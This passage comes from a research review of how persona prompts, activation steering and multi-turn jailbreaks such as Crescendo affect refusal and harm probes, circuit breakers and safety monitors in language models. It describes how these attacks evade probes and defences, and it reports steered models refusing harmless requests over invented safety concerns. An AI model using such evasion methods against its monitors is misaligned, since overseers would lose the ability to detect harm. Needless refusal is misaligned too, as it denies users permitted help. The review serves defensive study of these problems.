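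Refusals almost disappeared, but only 42.2% of the answers were harmful. Another 56.2% fell in the "neither" column, which Zhong and Li label "degenerate" and describe as typically incoherent or off-topic. But the label covers any answer that contains no stock refusal phrase and that neither judge flagged, so it would also include a polite evasion. Without any steering, 25.9% of Qwen's answers were in this category, and Llama's answers to 50 harmless questions all stayed coherent under the persona push. Some of the 56.2% may therefore be vague or evasive rather than garbled. Either way, the experiment is better evidence that the persona stops Llama's usual refusals than that it makes Llama helpful to an attacker.

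Zhong and Li didn't test a probe, but their steering method partly determines what one would detect. At layer 20, steering shifts activations by a constant amount, so the separation between harmful and harmless requests stays the same. Earlier layers don't change when the model reads the request, so a probe there would still detect harm even when the model stopped refusing, which would decouple harm detection from refusal. A persona set by a prompt may not preserve the harm signal, because the prompt can affect each request differently and at every layer.

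### Prompted and steered personas

Whether prompting or steering leads to more unsafe answers can depend on the model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave models 25 personality profiles, built from traits such as conscientiousness and agreeableness, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average rate was 17.3% when a system prompt described the personality and 61.8% when the team steered along trait directions. In Gemma-3-27B, prompting had the higher rate, at 31.6% compared with 10.8% for steering.

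When prompted, a highly conscientious and agreeable assistant was one of the safest profiles in Llama. When the team matched prompting and steering on how strongly the personality came through in ordinary conversation, Llama gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time with the prompt and 81.8% of the time with steering. The conscientiousness direction in Llama points partly away from the refusal direction, which may explain some of the difference. Zhong and Li's steering results might therefore not carry over to a user who asks for a compliant character, or to other models.

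Persona prompts can also make models refuse harmless requests. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) fitted a regression to these false refusals and found that the choice of model had the largest effect, but some personas also had large effects. Compared with the baseline persona, the odds of refusal were about 14 times as high for a Black persona and about 9 times as high for a White persona. A probe that detects refusal would presumably produce more false alarms for these prompts.

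### The Assistant Axis and persona drift

A compliant expert is one of many characters a model can adopt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations over the tokens of their answers. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the model's default behaviour. A model's position along the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, shows how close it is to its usual persona. The axis is similar to the direction along which the roles vary most, with reviewers and consultants near the Assistant end and bards and ghosts near the other.

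Moving along this axis changes how models handle harmful requests, though mostly not through refusal. When prompts assigned a malicious persona, models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Steering models towards the Assistant end made them give harmful answers much less often. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but redirected it towards something harmless. For instance, a model asked how to disrupt a polluting business suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage. Zhong and Li rebuilt the axis in their two smaller models, and its cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen.

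A model can also leave its default persona without anyone asking it to, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about the nature of AI.

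"Drift" suggests a slow build-up, but most of the movement seems to be a reaction to the latest message. The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, and only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. The user's messages themselves depend on the earlier conversation, so this doesn't rule out a cumulative effect. (Changes in the harm signal over a conversation are a separate question.)

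Distance from the Assistant only roughly predicts harmful answers. In another experiment, the team had the model play a role and answer an unrelated question, then asked it something harmful. The model's position on the axis during the first answer had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful second answers, which explained 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. First answers close to the Assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones.

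To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the activation's extent along the axis. With v for the axis scaled to length one and τ for the minimum, the rule is

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, the rule adds 2 units to an activation that extends only 3 units along the axis and leaves one that extends 7 unchanged. Applying this "activation capping" to several middle-to-late layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by almost 60% without lowering performance on four tests of general ability. The team chose the layers and τ by comparing results on these same tests, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new ones.

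These experiments don't include a harmfulness or refusal probe. Because the axis is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, movement along it alone would hardly change a refusal score. A real change of persona also involves other directions, which could change the score.

### The user the model believes it is addressing

Refusal also depends on the kind of person the model takes its user to be. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, showed this in Llama 2 13B with 100 requests reworded to sound less blatantly harmful. The model answered 39% of them without intervention and 52% when the team subtracted a direction for "the user is selfish" at layer 13 of 40. Stating the user's traits in the prompt was less effective. Of the virtuous traits a user could claim, only curiosity raised the response rate significantly, perhaps because the model treats users' claims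 of good character as suspicious.

Steering the perceived user worked better than steering the model's willingness to answer, which raised the response rate by only about 8% in relative terms. Ghandeharioun and colleagues built their willingness vector from yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model saw fit to respond, and Arditi and colleagues' method might have given a more effective direction. The comparison therefore doesn't show that persona directions are generally stronger than the refusal direction.

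The study also suggests that a user persona can affect how the model understands a request, before it decides whether to refuse. The researchers inserted activations from harmful requests into a second prompt that asked the model to explain them. The explanations were more charitable under some user personas. If personas do change the model's understanding, a trusted user persona might weaken the harm signal itself, whereas the compliant persona in Zhong and Li's work seems to act later, on refusal.

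In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to extract a model's picture of its user from natural conversations. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user had good or bad intentions. They then compressed the model's activation at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers, training the compression so that a second copy of the model, given these numbers but not the conversation, would give the same answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt's position along the resulting direction for good or bad intent predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.94. Pushing the activations towards good intent reduced refusals of StrongREJECT requests from 98% to 62%. Random pushes of the same size and a push that changed the user's perceived gender had much less effect.

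It is hard to tell whether this direction represents the user or the request. In a single prompt with no background, the main evidence of bad intent is the harmful request itself. About half of the training conversations came from WildJailbreak, where most examples of hostile users come from adversarial prompts. A direction that represents harmful requests could therefore predict refusal just as well, and pushing against it would also make the model more compliant. The gender control rules out a general effect of editing beliefs about the user, but it doesn't separate intent from harm. A more direct test would keep the request the same and vary a natural earlier conversation that reveals who is asking.

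Stating the user's traits may not be a good substitute for such a conversation. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that began with explicit cues about the user, then tested the probes on natural chats, using the model's own answers about the user as labels. The F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.43 in Llama, and by similar amounts in two other models. A test that opens with "I am a nurse" therefore might not show how a model infers a nurse's traits from what she writes.

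A single direction may also be too simple to describe a user. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (ICML 2026) divides user personas into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, and represents them with small subspaces of several directions instead of one general user direction. Positions along directions in these subspaces predicted whether the model would refuse individual prompts, and steering along them changed the user profile that the model inferred. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation* (Malik and ElSherief, 2026) similarly found that traces of the model's own persona remain detectable after removing the single direction that best reveals it. So if removing one persona direction doesn't restore refusal, the rest of the persona may still be suppressing it.

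### A preference probe under an evil persona

Persona can also change what a probe's score means. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and recorded which one each model chose to complete. They gave each task a preference value so that the values best explained these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict the values from the activation at the end of the user's message. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the values at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

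The direction affects refusal, although it is different from the refusal direction. Adding it to Gemma's activations raised compliance with a small set of harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it made Gemma refuse some harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns.

For the persona test, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful tasks with benign tasks on the same topics and wrote a compliant answer to each. They then took the probe's score at the end of each answer. Under Gemma's default persona, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than benign ones. When a prompt cast the model as a cruel character named Damien Kross, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher than benign ones on the same probe, which had not been retrained.

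This complete reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the prepared answer. At the same position in Qwen, the gap shrank but did not reverse. The gap also shrank in both models at the end of the user's message, where a monitor could still block the request before the model replies, but harmful tasks still scored lower. A monitor that reads the request would therefore separate harmful tasks from others less clearly, but their ranking would not reverse.

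Part of the change may come from the wording of the persona prompt. The researchers trained a second probe on a text-embedding model, which turns text into vectors and does not adopt a persona. This probe scored harmful tasks 3.23 points lower than benign ones under the default persona and 1.01 points lower under the evil one. The gap shrank by about two thirds but did not change sign.

A simple model shows how a probe can combine the two influences. Suppose the gap between harmful and benign tasks has a part c, which depends on the content of the task, and a part e, which depends on how the current persona evaluates it. The default persona disfavours harmful tasks, so both parts lower their scores. If the evil persona reverses e and leaves c unchanged, Gemma's results give

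−c − e = −4.52

−c + e = 1.15

so c is about 1.7 and e about 2.8. With c larger than e, the gap would shrink under the evil persona but keep its sign, as it did at the other positions. Data from the default persona can hardly separate the two parts, because harmful tasks are the ones it values least. Any probe trained only on the default persona could contain some of each, including one whose labels say "harmful" and "harmless".

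There is modest evidence that the probe follows the persona's own values. The evil persona's task values had a correlation of −0.15 with the default persona's, but the probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's values. If the probe had still been tracking the default persona's values, the second correlation should have been negative too. But a correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6% of the variation, so the probe would predict the evil persona's values poorly.

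### Truth probes under role-play

Probes for truth were more stable when a model played a character with false beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play historical figures and typical people of past eras. They compared false statements the character would have accepted with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible aether. They scored all the statements with probes trained on ordinary true and false sentences, on a scale where the average false sentence scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

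Prompts and examples in the character's voice produced convincing role-play with little change in these scores. Fine-tuning Llama on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. The effect was somewhat selective, since scores fell less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for those it would have rejected. Llama's behaviour was consistent with the small change, as the fine-tuned model defended the character's false beliefs only 14% of the time when a user challenged them. In one exchange described by Sturgeon and colleagues, the model kept speaking as Darwin but withdrew its claim about the aether, explaining that it was no physicist.

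Other kinds of fine-tuning changed more. Training on bad medical advice can cause emergent misalignment, a broad tendency to behave badly far outside the subject of the training data. In Llama, this training raised the scores of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. Open Character Training, a more thorough way of teaching a model a character, had an intermediate effect. The scores of the character's false beliefs rose by 0.12 or 0.20, depending on the layer, relative to those of falsehoods the character would have rejected.

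These methods also rotated the truth direction. The cosine between the original direction and a newly fitted one was about 0.58 after the training on bad medical advice and 0.40 after Open Character Training, compared with at least 0.8 after ordinary persona fine-tuning. By the cosine rule for round clusters, a probe from the original model would keep about 58% of the separation in the first case and 40% in the second. The team avoided this problem by fitting new probes to each fine-tuned model, but a developer can do this only if someone notices the change and collects new labelled examples.

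The stability under role-play also depends partly on how it was measured. Chat formatting shifted the raw scores, so the researchers reset the ends of the scale before comparing conditions. This is reasonable for studying what a model treats as true, but it removes the constant shift that would mislead a monitor with a fixed threshold. Formatting mattered even more in Llama's middle layers, where a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance at ranking true statements above false ones in a chat (layers 24 to 30), compared with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56.

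### Why one signal follows the persona and another does not

The preference and truth probes probably differ mainly in what they learned from their training labels. A preference probe learns from the model's choices, which change with the persona, while a truth probe learns from facts, which don't. Gilg and colleagues' results on true and false statements support this explanation. Under Gemma's default persona, their preference probe scored true statements 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones. When the prompt described a compulsive liar, it scored them lower by about the same amount. The probe separated true from false statements quite well, but apparently because the default persona prefers to say true things.

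Training on factual labels doesn't always prevent this. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to tell correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. When a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model had given a few reversed answers, the probe's ranking of answers reversed too. The same happened with a probe for ethical answers. The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the training data so that the probe would have to find a signal for factuality that didn't depend on what the model was supposed to say.

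Even the improved probe's scores changed with some roles. In a scripted argument between two copies of the model about whether they were conscious, its scores for questions about consciousness switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. In longer conversations where the model had adopted unusual views, scores for questions on the topic reversed, while scores for general facts stayed roughly the same. Science-fiction stories caused much smaller changes, even for questions on the topic of the story. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as an effect of the role the model is playing, not a lasting change in its knowledge.

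Where the probe is read may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Lampinen and colleagues read it at the model's own "yes" or "no", and the full reversal in Gilg and colleagues' harm test appeared at the end of the model's answer. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly read statements in the user's message, before the model had answered. But they got similar results when they put the statements in the model's own turn, so position can't be the whole explanation. The subject probably matters too, because the scientific errors of Darwin's time contradict facts that appear many times in the model's training data, while the evidence about its own consciousness is much less settled.

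A persona fine-tuned into the model's weights can affect a probe differently from one in the prompt. After Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadistic character, the original model's preference probe had a correlation of only −0.10 with the new character's preferences. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, a probe from the ordinary chat model still predicted the preferences of eleven fine-tuned characters better than the ordinary model's own preferences did.

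A harmfulness probe at the request position should behave more like a truth probe, since its labels describe the request and not the model's preferences. The results of Chowdhury and colleagues fit this, because most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests persisted at that position inside their role-play wrappers. But those wrappers presented harmful requests as professional analysis, and none cast the model as a character who enjoys causing harm. Such a character would prefer harmful requests, so it would be a harder test of whether the probe detects harm or only what conflicts with the default assistant's preferences.

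## Does the harm signal fade or grow over a conversation?

In a multi-turn attack, a user works towards a harmful goal over several messages without having to state it openly in any of them. A probe that works on single requests might fail here even without persona drift. Two studies of the harm signal in such attacks reached opposite conclusions. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) found that the activations for a harmful answer look more benign when more of the conversation comes before it. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) found that harmful conversations become easier to tell apart from harmless ones in later turns.

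### The same answer after more or less history

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocuous questions and escalates gradually, building on the model's replies. They ran it by hand against a hardened version of Llama-3-8B and collected five conversations that ended in a clearly harmful answer. The same attacks work against the ordinary model.

They then kept the final answer fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. With k = 1, the model read only the last user message and the answer. With k = 2, it also read the previous exchange, and so on up to the full conversation. Because the answer is fixed, any change in its activations must come from the history.

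To measure harm, the team trained probes on answer tokens from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single exchanges. The probes are small nonlinear networks with two hidden layers that label each token separately. Their accuracy on held-out data was 0.997 for the ordinary model and 0.999 for the hardened one. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team seems to have split the data by token, which would put tokens from the same answer in both the training and test sets.

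On the five attacks, the probes labelled fewer answer tokens harmful as k increased. The largest drop usually came between k = 1 and k = 2. With the full conversation included, the answers were closer to the harmless training examples than to the harmful ones. One attack didn't show the sharp early drop, perhaps because its subject was unlike the harmful examples in the training data.

When the team replaced the whole conversation with a blunt one-sentence request for the same thing, the probes labelled a considerably larger share of the tokens in these answers as harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each Crescendo message lacks explicit harmful content, so the model's activations stay in a benign region and it complies. Its activations still look benign at the last turn, even though the context by then contains everything the model needs for a harmful answer.

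Some of the effect comes from the model's own earlier replies. When the team blocked the final answer from drawing on those replies, the share of harmful labels rose in some attacks but changed little in others, where the user's messages probably had most of the influence.

All five conversations were successful attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't run harmless conversations through the same procedure, so they can't rule out that a long exchange on any subject moves the activations for an answer towards the "harmless" side of these probes. They acknowledge that the probes may respond to some difference other than harm between single exchanges and Crescendo conversations.

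### Why circuit breakers miss these attacks

The hardened model uses circuit breakers, a defence that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. Most safety training rewards a model for refusing, whereas circuit breakers change its activations directly. Let a be the original model's activation for a token in a harmful exchange, and a′ the activation of the copy in training. The copy learns to minimise

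loss = max(0, cos(a, a′)).

The loss starts at 1, because the two models are identical at first, and reaches 0 once a′ is perpendicular to a. With activations this different from the original ones, the model can no longer write a fluent harmful answer and may produce gibberish instead. A second loss keeps the activations for harmless exchanges close to the original ones.

Circuit breakers work well against single prompts. In the original tests by Zou and colleagues, single-turn attacks of kinds not used in training succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues automated Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, and ran it 20 times for each of ten harmful goals. It succeeded in 64.2% of attempts against the model without circuit breakers and 54.2% against the model with them. Even if all 200 attempts per model counted, that ten-point gap would be only about two standard errors, so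 it isn't certain that circuit breakers helped. With circuit breakers, the success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for one goal but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for another.

Differences in method probably don't explain the gap between 3.8% and 54.2%, because it is so large. The two figures come from different experiments with different goals and judges. The automatic judges' verdicts in the Crescendo runs also didn't always match the researchers' own criteria, so the team carried out the five attacks for the probe analysis by hand.

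The probe results suggest a reason for the failure. The model learns to redirect activations that resemble those from the harmful training exchanges. If an answer at the end of a Crescendo conversation produces activations that resemble those from harmless exchanges, the model doesn't redirect them.

For the hardened model, however, this evidence is partly circular. The team trained the probe on examples from the same two collections that circuit-breaker training pushes apart, and read them at layer 20, where that training acts. A "harmful" label from this probe therefore means roughly that the circuit breakers have engaged, and they failed to stop any of the five attacks. The ordinary model's probe showed the same decline, which is better evidence.

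### Measuring harm in the user's messages

Husieva and Alvarez measured the harm signal at the last token of the user's latest message, before the model answered. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on conversations of up to ten turns, generated with three automated attacks. The attacks were Crescendo; ActorAttack, which approaches the goal indirectly through people or characters connected to it; and X-Teaming, in which several agents plan and carry out a strategy. GPT-4o wrote the attacker's messages.

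Harm in a conversation could lie in the latest message, the history or the combination of the two. To separate these possibilities, Husieva and Alvarez gave the models four versions of the context.

| Context | What the model reads | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The whole conversation so far | The combined effect of message and history |
| None | Only the latest user message | Harm in the message itself |
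| Neutral | Harmless filler turns, then the plain harmful goal | The effect of coming late in a conversation |
| Compressed | The whole conversation as one user message | The effect of dividing it into turns |

They also computed four directions, each a difference between two average activations.

| Direction | Groups compared | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt harm | Harmful and harmless goals, each presented alone | Last token of the message |
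| Depth control | The same goals after harmless filler turns | Last token of the message |
| Multi-turn harm | Final messages of attacks and of harmless conversations | Last token of the message |
| Outcome | Final turns of successful and failed attacks | The token that ends the user's turn |

The researchers fitted the harm directions on goals from JailbreakBench, which pairs each of 100 harmful goals with a harmless one on the same topic. They tested the directions on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from WildJailbreak, chosen to be unlike the training goals.

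The AUROC for separating harmful from harmless conversations was low in early turns and much higher in middle and late turns. The increase was largest for the multi-turn direction, and for Crescendo and ActorAttack. The full conversation gave the best separation, and removing the earlier turns or compressing them into one message generally lowered the AUROC, so the conversation history contributed to the increase. The middle and late layers separated the two groups best.

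The multi-turn direction has an advantage in late turns because the researchers fitted it on final messages. A direction fitted on opening messages might have done better at the start. But this advantage can't fully explain the increase, which wasn't limited to the multi-turn direction.

Topic is a more serious concern because the training goals form matched pairs but the test goals don't. The harmless test goals include questions about roasting a turkey and slicing an array in Python, while the harmful ones are about entirely different subjects. Every turn adds words about the conversation's subject, so a direction that partly tracks topic would separate the two groups better in later turns and with the full history, even if the model's representation of harm stayed the same. Topic doesn't easily explain why compression lowers the AUROC, since a compressed conversation contains the same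 words.

The choice of harmless conversations can change a detector's AUROC substantially. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tests a different detector, GradSafe, on the user's side of conversations with Llama-3.1-8B. GradSafe pairs the user's text with a compliant opening ("Sure") and computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely (the gradient). The score is the cosine between this gradient and a fixed reference gradient from harmful single prompts. With windows of three messages, the AUROC for 537 human-written attacks was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic chats about subjects such as cooking and travel. It fell to 0.76 with 2,000 real conversations of similar length to the attacks. Husieva and Alvarez's harmless goals are closer to the synthetic chats, so their AUROCs may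 also be higher than they would be on real traffic.

### Each attack has its own direction

The multi-turn direction depends on which attack produced the conversations. Husieva and Alvarez found low to moderate cosine similarities between the directions from different attacks. The Crescendo and ActorAttack directions were the most similar, and the X-Teaming direction was closer to perpendicular to both. A direction from one attack still separated harmful from harmless conversations from another moderately well, though usually less well than those from its own. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that the attacks follow different paths through a broader harm subspace.

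A direction can have a low cosine with the right one and still transfer moderately well. For example, the two groups might be four standard deviations apart along the right direction, and a direction from another attack might have a cosine of 0.3 with it. If the clusters are round, the groups are then 1.2 standard deviations apart along that second direction. This gives an AUROC of about 0.80, so a direction more than 70° off can look fairly useful by this measure.

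It is less clear that the differences concern harm. Each attack program writes messages in its own style, and the multi-turn direction comes from comparing those messages with ordinary harmless dialogue. Part of each direction could reflect that style, which would lower the cosines between attacks even if the models represented harm identically in all of them. Sampling noise could lower them further. Comparing directions from two random halves of the same attack's conversations would give a baseline.

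Either way, a developer who refits a probe on Crescendo conversations can't assume it will work as well on X-Teaming. Lampinen and colleagues had a similar problem with their factuality probe, which still reversed in some conversations after they added opposite-day examples to its training data.

### A weak link to refusal

Husieva and Alvarez found only weak cosine similarity between the harm directions and the outcome direction. They interpret this as evidence that harm and refusal are partly distinct, consistent with Zhao and colleagues' work on single prompts.

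The outcome direction is only a rough proxy for refusal, as Husieva and Alvarez note. They counted an attack as successful if its final answer scored at least 0.5 on a rubric for harmful content, so a failed attack may have ended in either a refusal or an answer too vague to be useful.

The weak cosines are some evidence that the attacks don't succeed mainly by lowering the harm signal. If they did, successful attacks should score lower than failed ones along the harm direction, and the cosines should be clearly negative. But the two directions come from different tokens, and successful and failed attacks also differ in other ways, such as their goals, which pulls the cosines towards zero. A more direct test would compare the harm scores of successful and failed attacks on the same goal at the same token.

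*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a steady drift away from refusal-related representations in another set of multi-turn attacks, which build up a role over the conversation.

### Later messages may be more explicit

An attacker who builds up gradually must eventually make the harmful request. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that late messages may state the harmful intent more openly, which would strengthen the harm signal at those messages without any change in how the model represents harm.

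This could explain much of the growth from early to late turns, but it doesn't explain the central disagreement between the two studies. Both also varied the history before a fixed final turn. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared k = 1 with the full conversation, and Husieva and Alvarez compared no context with full context. The last message is the same in both conditions, so it can't become more explicit. Adding history still made the answers look less harmful in the first study and made harmful conversations easier to separate in the second.

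Later messages aren't always more explicit, either. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, started conversations with an openly harmful request and had a copy of the tested model play a persistent user. Across three models and two requests, 85% to 100% of the first replies were safe, but after about fifty exchanges only 15% to 44% were. Llama Guard, the classifier that judged both sides, tended to rate the user's messages as safer over the same period. A request for more detail, for example, can look harmless on its own and still serve the original goal. Salmani and Lewis didn't examine activations, but a probe that reacted only to explicit wording would presumably give lower scores as the replies became more harmful.

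### Token position

The two studies measured the signal at different tokens, where it could behave differently. The last token of a user message can reflect what the user is now asking for, given the earlier conversation. Tokens in the answer are part of a passage that may read like an ordinary explanation, especially after a conversation that has made the subject seem normal.

But answer tokens can carry a strong harm signal. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked activations while four open models answered jailbreak prompts, most of them single-turn. At the end of the prompt, the activations often overlapped with those for harmless prompts, but they moved towards the harmful region as the answer progressed. This happened almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. Chua and colleagues also found that the harm signal returned during the answer.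 So answer tokens don't generally look benign, as they did in Crescendo conversations. These findings are still compatible with the Crescendo result, because the signal could rise within each answer and still be weaker overall after a longer conversation.

The signal does not always grow on the user's side either. Sheta and colleagues scored human-written attacks against real conversations and varied how many user messages they combined into one input. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.81 for single messages to 0.74 for the full set. They attribute the drop to dilution by harmless messages, which pull the gradient away from the reference. For successful Crescendo attacks, the AUROC was 0.50 for single messages and 0.31 for groups of three, meaning that the grouped attacks usually scored lower than ordinary conversations. Husieva and Alvarez studied the same attack on the same model and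 found increasing separation. Both studies measured the user's side, so something other than the choice between user messages and model replies must explain the difference.

The dilution also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was slightly higher for all messages together (0.59) than for single messages (0.56), though both values are close to chance.

### A fixed direction or a refitted one

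Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes on single exchanges and applied them unchanged to conversations, whereas Husieva and Alvarez got their best results from a direction fitted on conversations. If the direction that separates harmful from harmless inputs rotates over a conversation, probes trained on single exchanges will lose accuracy even while those fitted on conversations gain it.

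For example, suppose the groups are 3 standard deviations apart for single prompts and 5 apart late in a conversation, but along a direction 70° from the original one. A linear probe fitted on single prompts would measure a late separation of only 5 × cos 70° = 1.7 standard deviations, so its AUROC would fall from 0.98 to 0.89. A probe fitted on late turns would have an AUROC above 0.999. Researchers would therefore report that the signal had faded or grown depending on which probe they used.

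This explanation fits several results. GradSafe also uses a fixed reference from single prompts, and it did worse on Llama with more context. The factuality probe of Lampinen and colleagues reversed on questions about a conversation's topic but not on general ones. If harm behaves the same way, the old probe would fail on the subject of the attack.

Rotation alone does not fully explain the results, though. Liu and colleagues used fixed reference regions from single prompts and still saw the signal rise in the answers. In Husieva and Alvarez's data, the directions fitted without attack conversations also seem to have done better in later turns, though by a smaller margin. Sheta and colleagues tried a reference built from multi-turn attacks, and it did slightly worse than the old one, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.78. But they tested it on only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations,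 far too few to detect such a small difference.

### Counting labels or ranking conversations

The studies also measure the signal's strength differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted how many tokens of a harmful answer crossed a fixed boundary. Husieva and Alvarez used AUROC, which doesn't depend on a fixed boundary. If all scores shift downwards over a conversation, only the token count falls.

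The same probe can show both trends. Suppose that early in a conversation harmful inputs score 3 on average and harmless ones score 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2. The probe flags 84% of the harmful inputs, and its AUROC is 0.92. If the averages later fall to 1 and −2, the probe flags only 16% of them, but its AUROC rises to 0.98. Someone who looked only at harmful inputs would conclude that the signal had almost disappeared.

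The experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues included no harmless conversations, so nobody can rule this out. One harmless exchange doesn't seem to cause a large shift. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), a gate that measures alignment with refusal activated on 93.0% of harmful prompts presented alone and on 89.5% after one harmless exchange on a related topic. Longer conversations could have a larger effect, but it may not keep growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues found in *Drift No More?* (2025) that models' outputs in ordinary tasks settled at a stable distance from a reference model's.

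Harmless conversations can shift too. Sheta and colleagues chose a threshold that falsely flagged 8.7% of their synthetic chats, but it flagged 90.9% of the real conversations. The AUROC of 0.76 on the same data does not reflect how unusable that threshold would be.

The most plausible explanation at present seems to be that the harm representation both shifts and rotates over a conversation. This would explain why a fixed probe labels fewer tokens as harmful while a refitted direction separates conversations better, even if the model still detects harm. The evidence that the harm signal itself grows is weaker, because topic and more explicit messages could produce much of the same increase.

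### Merging the conversation into one message

The studies also disagree on whether the division into turns matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues merged the entire history, including the model's own replies, into a single user message and left only the final answer in the assistant's turn. The share of answer tokens labelled harmful barely changed. When the hardened model answered the merged prompt itself, it gave a harmful answer in four of the five cases. They infer that the model treats text in its own earlier turns much like the same text in a user's message.

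Husieva and Alvarez found that merging generally lowered the AUROC. A common shift can't reconcile these results, because it would have the opposite effect, changing the labels but not the AUROC.

A floor effect might explain the difference. The probes already labelled few answer tokens harmful in the original conversations, so merging could hardly lower that number, and this measure might have missed a loss of separation. The small samples add to the uncertainty, since one result comes from five conversations and two versions of one model, and the other from three attacks and three models.

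A direction fitted on conversations with normal turns, or on single short prompts, could also lose accuracy on merged conversations just because the format is different. Fitting a new direction on merged conversations would show whether the harm signal is still there.

Lampinen and colleagues provide indirect evidence that authorship matters little. When they replayed conversations written by another model as if Gemma 3 had taken part in them, Gemma 3's factuality representations changed in much the same way as in a conversation it had produced itself. The replayed replies still appeared in the assistant's turn, so the experiment changed who wrote the text but not where the turn markers were, and the result doesn't directly support merging.

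### An experiment that would decide

To distinguish these explanations, researchers could write pairs of conversations with the same topic, number of turns and gradual build-up, but only one in each pair would lead towards something harmful. Both would end with the same short message, such as a request for more detail, so any difference in the harm signal at that message would have to come from the history. A second set of pairs could vary how explicit the messages are.

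They would replay these conversations to each model with different amounts of history, with harmless filler in place of the history, and with everything merged into one message. They would apply two probes at every user message and throughout the final answers. They would fit the first on single prompts and keep its original threshold, and refit the second on separate conversations at the same token position and with the same amount of history. They would report the average scores of harmful and harmless conversations separately, along with the AUROC.

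| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Token position | Even with refitted probes, separation grows at the user's messages and shrinks in the answers |
| Rotation | The single-prompt probe loses separation at both positions, but the refitted probe does not |
| Common shift | The single-prompt probe flags fewer harmful conversations, but its AUROC stays the same |
| More explicit messages | Separation stops growing when early and late messages are equally explicit |
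| Topic | Separation stops growing when harmful and harmless conversations share a topic |

Conversations like those of Salmani and Lewis would also be useful, because they begin with an explicit request and become less explicit. If the harm score stayed high at innocuous late messages, the model would have to be retaining information about the harm from earlier turns. If the score fell while the replies became more harmful, a monitor would have to keep track of earlier warnings instead of relying on the latest message.

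The experiment should also cover a range of model sizes. Both studies of the harm signal used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Lampinen and colleagues found that factuality representations in Gemma 3 models changed little over a conversation at 4 billion parameters, more at 12 billion and the most at 27 billion.

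## Does a long prompt or a long chain of reasoning weaken the signal?

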